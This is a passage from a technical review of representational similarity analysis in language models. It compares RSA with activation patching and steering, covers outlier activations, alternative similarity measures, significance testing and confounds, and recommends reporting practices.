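summed over all tokens. D was lower for concept vectors in all four models. But a vector that did nothing would have a D of zero, so weaker vectors have an advantage on this measure. It supports the claim of stability only together with evidence, as in the *salty* example, that the concept vectors had a substantial effect.

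In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors did very little when the prompt contained no examples. Accuracy was about 50 per cent with function vectors and 14 per cent with concept vectors in Llama 8B, and 58 and 2 per cent in Llama 70B. Concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts also performed only slightly better than the unsteered baseline, whereas in the 2026 study they raised the probability of *sweet* by 35 points. The two studies used different sets of concepts to choose their heads, so the stability across formats may depend on such details.

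Function vectors can also work across more varied prompts than the *salty* example suggests. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For the tasks that worked best in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector from one wording on another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. All the wordings were prompts for a direct answer, so the problem may arise mainly when the type of question or the language changes. Nadaf also made the vectors differently, by subtracting the model's average activation without examples from its average with them. That difference includes the output of every head up to the layer where the activations were measured, so it could also contain concept vectors.

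### Patching from one format into another

Patching within a single format might favour heads that depend on the format. Opiełka and colleagues checked this in Llama 70B by copying activations from clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. If the concept heads carried a usable signal independent of format, they should have had an advantage in this test.

They did not appear among the top five heads in any of the six combinations. When the corrupted prompt was open-ended, three or four of the top five heads had also been in the top five in the original patching, and the largest average effect was between 0.12 and 0.41. The researchers conclude that function-vector heads are the main causal drivers in all formats.

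The evidence is weak for multiple-choice prompts. Copying activations into them from English and French open-ended prompts gave maximum effects of only 0.02 and 0.01, so hardly any head restored the answer and the ranking of heads depends on very small differences. The model had to answer with a letter, and an activation from an open-ended prompt may lack the information needed to choose one.

Copying in the other direction worked much better. Activations from multiple-choice prompts had a maximum effect of 0.23 on English open-ended prompts, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. A likely reason is that the vectors share a small component that later layers can use but that barely affects their cosine similarity. If so, function vectors are more abstract than their similarity matrices suggest. Researchers could look for such a component by training a probe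 on the function vectors of open-ended prompts and testing it on those of multiple-choice prompts. They could also transplant activations for the wrong concept, which should have no effect if the shared component encodes the relation.

### Missed by patching, or barely used

The two rankings do not settle what RSA found. Advocates of RSA can argue that patching missed a real representation of the concept. The concept vectors steered the model on new prompts and in several formats, so the structure is more than an artefact of the similarity measure. Patching failed to find the heads behind it even when Opiełka and colleagues ran it on more varied prompts.

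An interventionist can reply that patching ranked these heads low because the model hardly uses them for the task. On this view, RSA found an accurate summary of the prompt that contributes little to the answer. The steering results don't refute this, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, and a model may respond to an amplified vector that makes little difference at its normal strength.

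Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations. Concept heads may detect which relation the examples share, while function heads use it to produce a suitable answer. This would match earlier research that found some features active whenever a text mentions capital cities and others active only immediately before the model names one. Alternatively, concept heads may belong to a backup circuit that works independently of the function heads. In support, they note that the two kinds of head lie at similar depths and that patching did not select the concept heads.

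Some evidence in the 2025 study fits the idea of detection. Alignment with the concept matrix and accuracy both rose as the number of examples in the prompt grew from one to five. Concept vectors also reflected the right concept on many of the 132 open-ended prompts that the model answered wrongly, as would happen if the model identified the relation but produced the wrong word. However, a backup circuit would also receive the example pairs and could represent their relation whether or not the answer was right.

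Neither study ran the more direct test of disabling the concept heads and checking whether the function heads still carried the concept. The function heads should lose it if they depend on the concept heads to detect it, and keep it if the two work independently.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by an overlapping team, did test whether removing concept heads affects accuracy. The researchers gave 17 models abstract patterns to continue, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B, with words in place of the letters. They ranked the heads once by patching and once by RSA, as before. They then set the outputs of increasing numbers of heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

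Removing the heads ranked by patching reduced performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, and this gap was largest with 12.5 per cent of heads removed. For concept heads, which RSA selected, the largest gap was 20.7 points, with 19.5 per cent removed. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads, removing concept heads reduced performance more than random removal in all 17 models. The interventionist's reply therefore needs qualifying, at least for this task, because the models did depend on the heads that RSA selected, though much less than on those selected by patching.

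The 20.7 points may still overstate the role of concept heads. In Llama 70B, 19.5 per cent is about 1,000 heads, and that many will include many that also rank high on patching. The random sets also didn't match the concept heads' layers, so part of the damage may come from removing heads at an important depth. Removing concept heads while leaving the top function heads in place would separate these effects.

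Another experiment in the same study found that an intact representation of the pattern is not enough for a correct answer. Removing 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated elements in Llama 70B lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, but a probe on later concept heads still identified the pattern on every trial.

### What interventions can miss

Patching one head at a time misses heads that work only in combination. Suppose a model can answer correctly only when two heads both carry the relation. On a corrupted prompt neither does, so restoring one has no effect and both score zero. Concept heads might have scored low for this reason, since concept vectors combine the outputs of several heads in three of the four models. Removing one of the two heads from a clean run would show that it matters.

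Removing a head can understate its role when heads are redundant, since if either of two heads is enough for the correct answer, removing one changes nothing. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* acknowledges that redundancy may explain some of its small effects. For instance, removing heads that attend to the odd one out in a sequence did less damage on average than removing random heads, even though that element is also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns. The models may not use these heads, or other heads may provide the same information.

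Both tests can miss a backup head. Opiełka and colleagues cite studies of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensated after researchers had disabled the main ones. A head that contributes only in such cases does nothing useful on a clean prompt, so removing it makes no difference and transplanting its clean activation doesn't help. If concept heads are a backup, that would explain their low patching scores, and their effect should appear only after a researcher has disabled the function heads.

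Successful steering is also weaker evidence about a model's representations than it may seem. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with features that a separate method had identified in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector worked because it represented its concept, breaking it down into these features should have recovered the feature for that concept. It did so in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, even when a match among any of the 20 strongest features counted as a success.

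Nadaf found a similar gap using the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to earlier activations to see which tokens they make most likely. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, function vectors steered the model successfully even though the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. In those five cases, a trained classifier found information that the logit lens, which has no fitted weights, had missed.

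Patching identifies components that affect the answer without showing what they represent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* notes that an influential token may carry information about the task or merely pass on an intermediate signal. The patching scores in the 2026 study did not reveal that function vectors mix the concept with the format of the question. The researchers first saw this mixing in the similarity matrices and then confirmed it by steering.

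## How far the analyst's choices decide the result

RSA fits no weights to labelled data, so two researchers who make the same choices will get the same score from the same activations, but different choices can lead to very different scores. The table lists the main choices in a comparison with a hypothesis matrix.

| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which properties vary, and which vary together |
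| Component | Whether the score describes a whole layer or a single head, and at what depth |
| Pooling | Which tokens count, and whether prompt length matters |
| Standardisation | How much each unit contributes to the similarities |
| Similarity measure | Whether differences in direction, length or position count |
| Correlation | How ties and extreme similarities affect the score |
| Hypothesis matrix | Whether the property is all-or-nothing or graded, and how high the score can go |

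An analyst who can choose among five layers, two pooling methods, vectors with or without standardisation, two similarity measures and three correlation coefficients has 120 ways to test the same hypothesis on the same prompts. If the activations had nothing to do with the hypothesis, about six of the 120 analyses would still pass a test at the 0.05 level on average. Reporting only the best result would mislead readers, even though the analyst fitted no weights.

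### One large coordinate

The four invented prompt vectors were (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Prompts 1 and 2 share a slope, as do prompts 3 and 4, and the Spearman alignment with the slope hypothesis was about 0.87. If the layer gains a third unit, with the values 20, −20, 20 and −20 for the four prompts, every vector has a squared length of 5 + 400 = 405. The third unit adds 400 to some dot products and subtracts 400 from the rest.

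| Pair | Hypothesis | Cosine, two units | Cosine, three units | Cosine, three units standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.978 | 0.2 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.978 | 0.2 |
| 1–4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.998 | −0.867 |
| 2–3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.998 | −0.867 |
| 1–3 | 0 | −1 | 0.975 | −0.333 |
| 2–4 | 0 | −1 | 0.975 | −0.333 |

When the third unit is included, the same-slope pairs rank in the middle, with two different-slope pairs above them and two below. The Spearman alignment is exactly 0, and the Pearson alignment falls from 0.99 to −0.49. But a probe could still separate the slopes perfectly by adding the first two units, which haven't changed. Their sum is 3 for one slope and −3 for the other.

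Standardising subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The means here are already zero. The standard deviations are about 1.58 for the first two units and 20 for the third, so dividing by them puts all three on the same scale. The Spearman alignment returns to 0.87. The Pearson alignment is also 0.87, below its original 0.99, because the third unit still has some influence.

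A large unit does no harm if it never varies. If the third unit were 20 for every prompt, all six cosines would lie between 0.975 and 0.998, but their order and the alignment would stay the same. Very high cosines therefore do not mean that the analysis has failed.

A constant shift can still distort the result if it makes some vectors longer than others. Adding 10 to both of the original units for every prompt lowers the Spearman alignment from 0.87 to −0.43. Euclidean distances would have left it at 0.87, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. Subtracting the mean first also removes the shift.

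Ignoring position can discard useful information, however. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Framed RSA*, point out that two sets of activations with the same geometry but different average levels can affect later layers differently, because many units respond only above a threshold. They add two reference patterns to each set of activations, one all zeros and one with the same nonzero value for every unit, and use the distances to these patterns to capture where the activations lie. In a test with ten copies of an image-recognition network, each trained from a different random start, the extra patterns made it easier to match corresponding layers.

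### Outlier dimensions in real models

Real language models have units like the invented third one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each unit contributes to the cosine between two token vectors. Unit i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and these contributions add up to the whole cosine. The researchers averaged them over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models of that period, each with 768 numbers per token. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single unit supplied 99.6 per cent of the average cosine. The largest share in GloVe's fixed word vectors was 10.5 per cent.

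A unit with the same value for every token would be harmless, so they also removed the most dominant units and checked how well the rest predicted the original cosine similarities. With the top unit removed, the remaining units explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in XLNet's last layer and 4.6 per cent in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, they still explained 82 per cent after one unit was removed, but only 23 per cent after three were. Which tokens counted as similar in these layers therefore depended mostly on one to three of the 768 units.

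Timkey and van Schijndel set some of these units to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and the models' predictions hardly changed. The units responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so an RSA score from these layers could largely reflect punctuation and position.

Outlier units can also lead to false conclusions about how representations change with depth. With raw cosines, agreement with human ratings of word similarity seemed to decline in the models' late layers. After standardisation, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Timkey and van Schijndel note that the apparent decline resembles the result of a 2020 RSA study of GPT-2, which found a human-like bias in the middle layers that seemed to fade in the final ones.

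Standardisation worked best of the corrections tested, improving results everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier units varied widely. In the four-prompt example, the unit that alternates between 20 and −20 already has a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean does not change it.

### Massive activations in newer models

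Recent models still produce extreme values, now called massive activations. A value usually counts as massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found such values in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest activation in each model ranged from 122 in a small Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size alone doesn't explain the range, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a lower peak than the 2-billion-parameter version. In 22 of the 24 models the peak was in the residual stream, so analyses of whole layers are probably more exposed to extreme values than analyses of single heads.

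*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations originate in one layer, are carried forward by the residual stream, and stay highly consistent across inputs. They also seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models had a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the usual outlier formed inside that channel, in a fixed dimension at the start of the text.

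The pooling method matters when the start token has an outlier value. Using only the last token avoids the outlier, but averaging over tokens includes it. A value of 20,000 at the first token adds 200 to the average of a 100-token prompt and 400 to that of a 50-token prompt. The unit's average therefore depends on prompt length, which could distort any experiment where longer prompts contain more examples. Taking the maximum gives 20,000 at any prompt length, so subtracting the mean across prompts removes it. Yousefi and colleagues standardised their vectors and tried both averages and maxima, which guards against some of these effects.

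Outliers also complicate comparisons between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to predict words and grammatical features such as tense. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A few directions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, yet probes still predicted the grammatical features accurately. RSA on raw activations might therefore give Llama a much higher score than Qwen for a property that probes predict equally well from both.

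However, standardising gives a nearly constant, noisy unit the same weight as one that varies strongly with the property. It also makes the similarity of two prompts depend on the others in the set, because new prompts change the standard deviations. And it reduces the influence of outlier units, which may carry information the model uses. Units' effects on the cosine matched their effects on the predictions more closely in BERT than in XLNet or GPT-2. Reporting results with and without standardisation shows how much they depend on it.

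### Centred kernel alignment and other measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most popular alternatives to RSA for comparing two networks. The researcher subtracts each unit's mean in both networks and then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives a matrix K for the first network and L for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

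Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. Unlike RSA with cosines, it gives more weight to inputs with long activation vectors, and its sums include the diagonal, which compares each input with itself. CKA is just as vulnerable to outliers. Adding the third unit to the invented two-unit layer produces a layer whose CKA with the original is about 0.01, even though it still contains both original units.

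Measures that ignore the same kinds of difference, such as rotation and overall scale, can also disagree. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters using four such measures. The measures' rankings of which models were most alike had an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 on a set of commonsense questions and 0.65 on programming problems. Changing the inputs mattered as much as changing the measure, since the results for the two datasets correlated at 0.34 on average.

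Disagreement between measures doesn't show which one is right, so *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 measures on six tests where there are independent grounds for saying which representations should count as similar. Two tests check whether networks with similar representations also have similar accuracy or similar outputs. Three use groups of networks trained in different ways: on partly random labels, on data with misleading shortcuts, or on altered copies of the data. The sixth checks whether layers close together in a network score as more alike than layers far apart.

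The table shows results for BERT on the sentiment of film reviews. Aligned cosine similarity compares the vectors after rotating one network's space to fit the other's, and Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between two networks. The scores in the three training tests are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups. The others are Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better.

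| Test | RSA | CKA | Aligned cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Similar outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

No measure was best throughout. Across all the tests, CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. RSA came fifth, thirteenth and second by median rank. How the activations were prepared also mattered. Two of the 24 measures differ only in whether they first rescale each network's activations to the same overall size. In the random-label test on BERT, the measure that rescales scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86.

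ReSi compares networks with one another, so it can't show which measure is best for testing a hypothesis matrix. But it does suggest that researchers should choose a measure because it suits their question, not because it is popular.

### Pairs that share prompts

The 256 line prompts of Yousefi and colleagues give 32,640 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 255 of them. The standard formula for the significance of a correlation assumes that observations are independent, so with 32,640 pairs, a correlation of 0.011 would count as significant at the 0.05 level.

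A permutation test avoids the formula. The researcher keeps the similarity matrix as it is, randomly reassigns the labels among the prompts, rebuilds the hypothesis matrix and calculates the alignment again. After K shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (K + 1)

Labels have to be shuffled across whole prompts, because shuffling the entries of the hypothesis matrix one by one would treat the pairs as independent and make chance scores look less variable than they are.

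In the four-prompt example, there are only three ways to divide the prompts into two groups of two. The correct grouping gives a Spearman alignment of 0.87, and the other two give 0 and −0.87. Shuffling the prompts therefore can't give a p below 1/3, even though the correct grouping scores highest. Shuffling the six pairs instead gives 15 ways to mark two of them as sharing a slope, so the same data would give p = 1/15. With two equal groups, shuffling prompts can give a p below 0.05 only if there are at least eight of them, because eight prompts split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

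Larger designs often have groups within groups. The 256 line prompts describe only 16 lines, and shared digits may give prompts about the same line similar representations. Shuffling the prompts individually would break up these groups, so a layer that distinguishes individual lines could pass the test without representing slope. A stricter test keeps each line's prompts together and reassigns slopes to whole lines. If each slope belongs to two lines, there are 2,027,025 ways to pair up the 16 lines, which is enough to allow a small p-value.

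Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the alignment score would change with other prompts, which a permutation test doesn't show. The bootstrap repeatedly draws prompts from the original set with replacement and recalculates the score. When a prompt is drawn twice, researchers have to leave out the similarity between the two copies, which is 1. What they resample should also match the conclusion they want to draw. Resampling antonym and synonym prompts shows how stable the score is for those two relations. To support a claim about relations in general, researchers need to start with a large sample of relations and resample the relations themselves.

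Neuroscientists also estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect hypothesis could reach given how much the data vary between people. They typically correlate each person's similarity matrix with the group average. A single language model has no direct equivalent, since the same prompt normally produces the same activations. Ties in the hypothesis matrix still limit the score, and researchers can calculate that limit. They could also compare the similarity matrices from two paraphrased versions of the prompts to estimate how much of the pattern depends on wording.

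Trial-level RSA, another method from neuroscience, gives each prompt its own score by correlating its row in the similarity matrix with the same row in the hypothesis matrix. This partly removes one of RSA's limitations, because a researcher can then check whether a model answers higher-scoring prompts more accurately. But the scores aren't independent. The similarity between any two prompts enters both prompts' scores, and each score depends on which other prompts are in the set.

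### Scores that rise with width and depth

Large networks can look alike for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects, one from the number of units in a layer and the other from the number of layers.

The width effect is easiest to see in CKA. In a wide layer, an input's dot product with itself is a sum of thousands of positive terms, while the dot product of two unrelated inputs is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. The diagonal therefore dominates both matrices, and they agree there whatever the networks compute. For two unrelated layers with d independent units each and n inputs, CKA is roughly

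d / (n + d)

With 8,192 units and 256 prompts, the figure is 0.97. Correlations between units in real models lower it, but it still rises with the number of units per input.

Gröger and colleagues expect the same problem in measures built on all pairwise distances, among which they include RSA. Removing the diagonal protects RSA more than this suggests. RSA's correlation, averaged over every way of shuffling the prompts, is exactly zero at any width, as in the four-prompt case, where 0.87, 0 and −0.87 average to zero.

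RSA does not correct for the effect of network depth on scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper networks, which have more pairs of layers, tend to get a higher best match by chance. The same problem arises when researchers score every attention head and keep the best. Among 5,120 independent heads with no relation to the hypothesis, the top score would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

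To correct both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare the observed score with scores from shuffled data. They keep one network's activations in place, shuffle which input goes with which row in the other network, and recalculate the score 200 times. The threshold τ is the value that marks off roughly the top 5 per cent of these scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

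or zero if the observed score s is below τ. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

When a researcher reports the maximum score over layers, the shuffled data have to go through the same search. The researcher applies each shuffle to all the layers at once and records the highest resulting score. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in simulations with random activations, scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself kept them stable.

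Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine a claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, even images and text, grow more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with model size.

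A measure of shared neighbours was much more robust, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. For each input, it counts how many of the ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. By chance the overlap would be about 1 per cent, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. A standard RSA correlation uses all the pairs, so it could miss this agreement, but researchers can calculate neighbour overlap from the same similarity matrices.

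### RSA with fitted weights

A single hypothesis matrix can't show how much each of several properties contributes. Some versions of RSA therefore learn weights. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, described sentences by 12 linguistic features, such as tense and word frequency. For each pair of sentences they listed the 12 differences in a vector f and predicted the distance between the model's activations as

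√(fᵀ W f)

The matrix W holds a weight for each feature and each pair of features, 78 in all. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. Jalouzot and colleagues measured how much a feature matters by shuffling its differences and seeing how far the correlation fell.

Across 43 language models, the correlation was about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers and peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers. These figures come from sentences left out of training. The data must be split by sentence, because a random split of the pairs would put the same sentence in both the training and held-out sets.

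Like the weighted version of RSA that Ormerod and colleagues tried, this method is no longer parameter-free. It also does not recover a property that affects only one faint unit, because the weights apply to the features, not the activations. Weighting the units could help, but the analysis would then be learning which parts of the activations to read, as a probe does.

### Fixing the choices in advance

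An advocate of RSA can reply that researchers need not exploit these choices. They can write down the layers, pooling method, similarity measure and hypothesis before running the model, then vary them afterwards to see whether the result holds. RSA takes little compute, so a study can report all 120 combinations in the earlier example. If most of them agree, the choice of method matters little. Researchers can also choose the settings on half of the prompts and report the score on the other half.

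Probe results also depend on the analyst's choices. Li and Subramani had to choose the layers, which piece of a split word to use, the penalty on large weights, the size of the non-linear probe and the control labels. The choice of model component also made a large difference. In middle layers, probes identified a word's base form with an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs. Confounded inputs can mislead both probes and representational similarity analysis.

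Probes have one practical advantage over RSA, which is that researchers can choose a probe's penalty by its accuracy on held-out prompts, a standard that doesn't depend on the hypothesis they hope to confirm. RSA has no comparable way to choose between cosine and Euclidean distance, because a higher alignment doesn't mean that the measure is better. The RSA calculation is parameter-free, but the analyst could still have obtained different results by making other choices.

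A sound RSA study reports:

- the prompts, and which of their properties vary together
- the component, layer, pooling method and similarity measure, and which of these the researchers fixed in advance
- the results with and without standardisation, and with at least one other similarity measure
- the correlation coefficient and the highest score that ties allow
- a p-value from shuffling whole prompts, or whole groups of related prompts, that repeats any search over layers or heads
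- the range of scores from resampling the prompts
- the scores for rival hypotheses on the same activations
- for any fitted weights, the score on inputs left out of the fitting

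## What a matching pattern of similarities says about content

Even when a study handles outliers, ties and significance tests properly, a strong correlation between a layer's similarity matrix and a hypothesis matrix shows only that prompts sharing the hypothesised property tend to have similar activations. The model may not represent that property, because the activations may be similar for another reason, such as shared words, length or topic. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because a model can compute a property perfectly while very little of its activity reflects that property.

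### Different features with the same similarities

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary systems that process pictures of objects. One responds only to how shiny a surface is, and the other only to overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, while dogs are neither, so both systems treat balloons and bulbs as similar and dogs as different. Their similarity matrices match, even though neither system has any information about the feature the other uses.

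Dujmović and colleagues call shininess and shape *second-order confounds* in this set of pictures. An ordinary confound only has to differ between categories, as grass would if it appeared in every photograph of a dog. A second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories, so categories with similar surfaces have similar shapes too.

To see whether this could happen in real networks, the researchers trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on small photographs in ten categories. One copy learned from the ordinary photographs. For three others, they set a single pixel in each photograph at a position that gave away its category. The three copies differed in how the ten positions were arranged:

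- In the matched arrangement, categories that the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together.
- In the unrelated arrangement, the distances between pixels had nothing to do with the ordinary network's distances.
- In the reversed arrangement, similar categories had pixels far apart.

All three copies came to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was present and at about chance level when it was missing. The ordinary network ignored the pixel. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the copy with the matched arrangement was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The other two arrangements gave much lower scores, and without the pixel all three copies scored low.

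The researchers placed the matched pixels using the distances they wanted to reproduce, and no natural set of photographs is produced that way. A later experiment in the same paper used only the hierarchy of the categories, placing the pixels for animate things near one another and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Placing the pixels at random lowered the match.

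Many features follow such a hierarchy. For example, dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that misleading matches are plausible in practice, but acknowledge that their experiments don't show that a confound explains any published result.

Text has similar hierarchies, since prompts on related topics also tend to share vocabulary and style. Hypothesis matrices of only ones and zeros are even easier to match by accident, because they don't specify which categories are closer together. Any feature that is more alike within categories than between them, including an ordinary confound, will raise the score.

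Holists in the philosophy of mind could reply that these matches are not misleading. They hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same pattern of similarities would represent the same things, whichever features they had picked up. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even a holist should worry when the match disappears on a different set of inputs, as it did when they removed the pixel. They add that most psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which feature of the world a system responds to. Researchers who ask whether a layer encodes the antonym relation or the layout of the question want the same kind of answer.

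### Separating a property from its confounds

The best protection against a confound is to choose inputs in which it varies independently of the property. A crossed design does this by combining every value of the property with every value of the confound. Opiełka and colleagues used one with seven relations and three question formats. Across all pairs of their prompts, the matrices for shared relation and shared format correlate at about −0.003, so a head that encoded only the format would score close to zero on the relation matrix.

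Each additional confound multiplies the number of combinations a crossed design needs. Adding four prompt lengths and five topics to that design would turn 21 combinations into 420. Some confounds can't be crossed at all. For example, a prompt that illustrates antonyms has to contain antonyms, so its wording can't vary fully independently of the relation it illustrates.

When the inputs are already fixed, an analyst can use partial correlation. This measures how well the hypothesis matrix h matches the similarity matrix s after removing what a confound matrix c can account for:

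r(s, h | c) = [r(s, h) − r(s, c) · r(h, c)] / √{[1 − r(s, c)²] · [1 − r(h, c)²]}

Suppose that a layer's similarities correlate at 0.40 with a matrix for shared relation and at 0.60 with a matrix for shared words, and that the two matrices correlate at 0.50 with each other. Controlling for shared words reduces the correlation with shared relation from 0.40 to (0.40 − 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.14, so most of the apparent match with the relation disappears.

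The correction depends on how well the confound matrix measures the confound. If the analyst counts exact word matches, *big* and *bigger* count as unrelated, so any similarity between the model's representations of them remains in the data and may be mistaken for the relation. Partial correlation can also remove a real effect when the property and the confound nearly always occur together, because few pairs in the data then have one without the other.

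Analysts can also compare the scores of rival hypothesis matrices, as in *Beyond Language*, if the matrices can reach similar maximum scores despite their tied values. They then don't have to decide in advance which property is the real one and which is the nuisance.

All these remedies depend on someone thinking of the confound. Dujmović and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty when the second matrix comes from a brain or another network, because natural images contain confounds that nobody has identified and that may be present throughout the dataset. They know of no statistical method that can remove these completely. They are more favourable to matrices that researchers write from a theory, since each matrix then represents a clear hypothesis. Even so, the similarities in the model's activations can still have a source that none of the matrices describes.

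### Features that occupy little of the activity

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of the same input, a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, A. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd:

easy = A  
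hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The network had a separate output for each feature, and by the end of training both outputs were correct on every new input. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

A simple calculation shows what this does to RSA. Suppose that the features are independent, that each is 1 half the time, that they lie along separate directions, and that the rest of the variance is spread thinly over many other dimensions. If the analyst subtracts the mean activation and uses dot products as similarities, the Pearson alignment with a matrix of pairs that share a feature's value is roughly

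v / √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v is that feature's share of the variance and v₁ and v₂ are the shares of both features. The alignment comes to about 0.995 for the easy feature and 0.10 for the hard one. On these scores the network would seem barely to represent a feature that it never gets wrong. The invented layer with a single faint unit had the same problem, but here the imbalance came from ordinary training.

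The network also used the faint feature. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added this difference to the network's activations or subtracted it. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input, and the other answer stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy one, even though the hard feature accounted for little of the variance in the activations.

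Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and training it on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Frequency also has an effect, as features present in 10 per cent of the training examples ended up with less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations*, 2020) point out that different solutions can produce different dissimilarity matrices. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might first compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then answer 1 when both conditions are true. Another might compute "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then answer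 1 when either condition is true.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network with the units "at least one" and "not both" gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical activations and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart. The other network swaps these two pairs. The remaining four distances are equal within each network, so the Spearman correlation between the two dissimilarity matrices is −1, even though both networks compute the same function.

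Similarities can differ even when the units compute the same thing. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, model four units that respond to directions around a circle, each with its own preferred direction. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not change how well a linear readout can recover the input. But for test directions 90 degrees apart, the dot product of the activations is sin φ cos φ, which varies with φ from 0 to 0.5.

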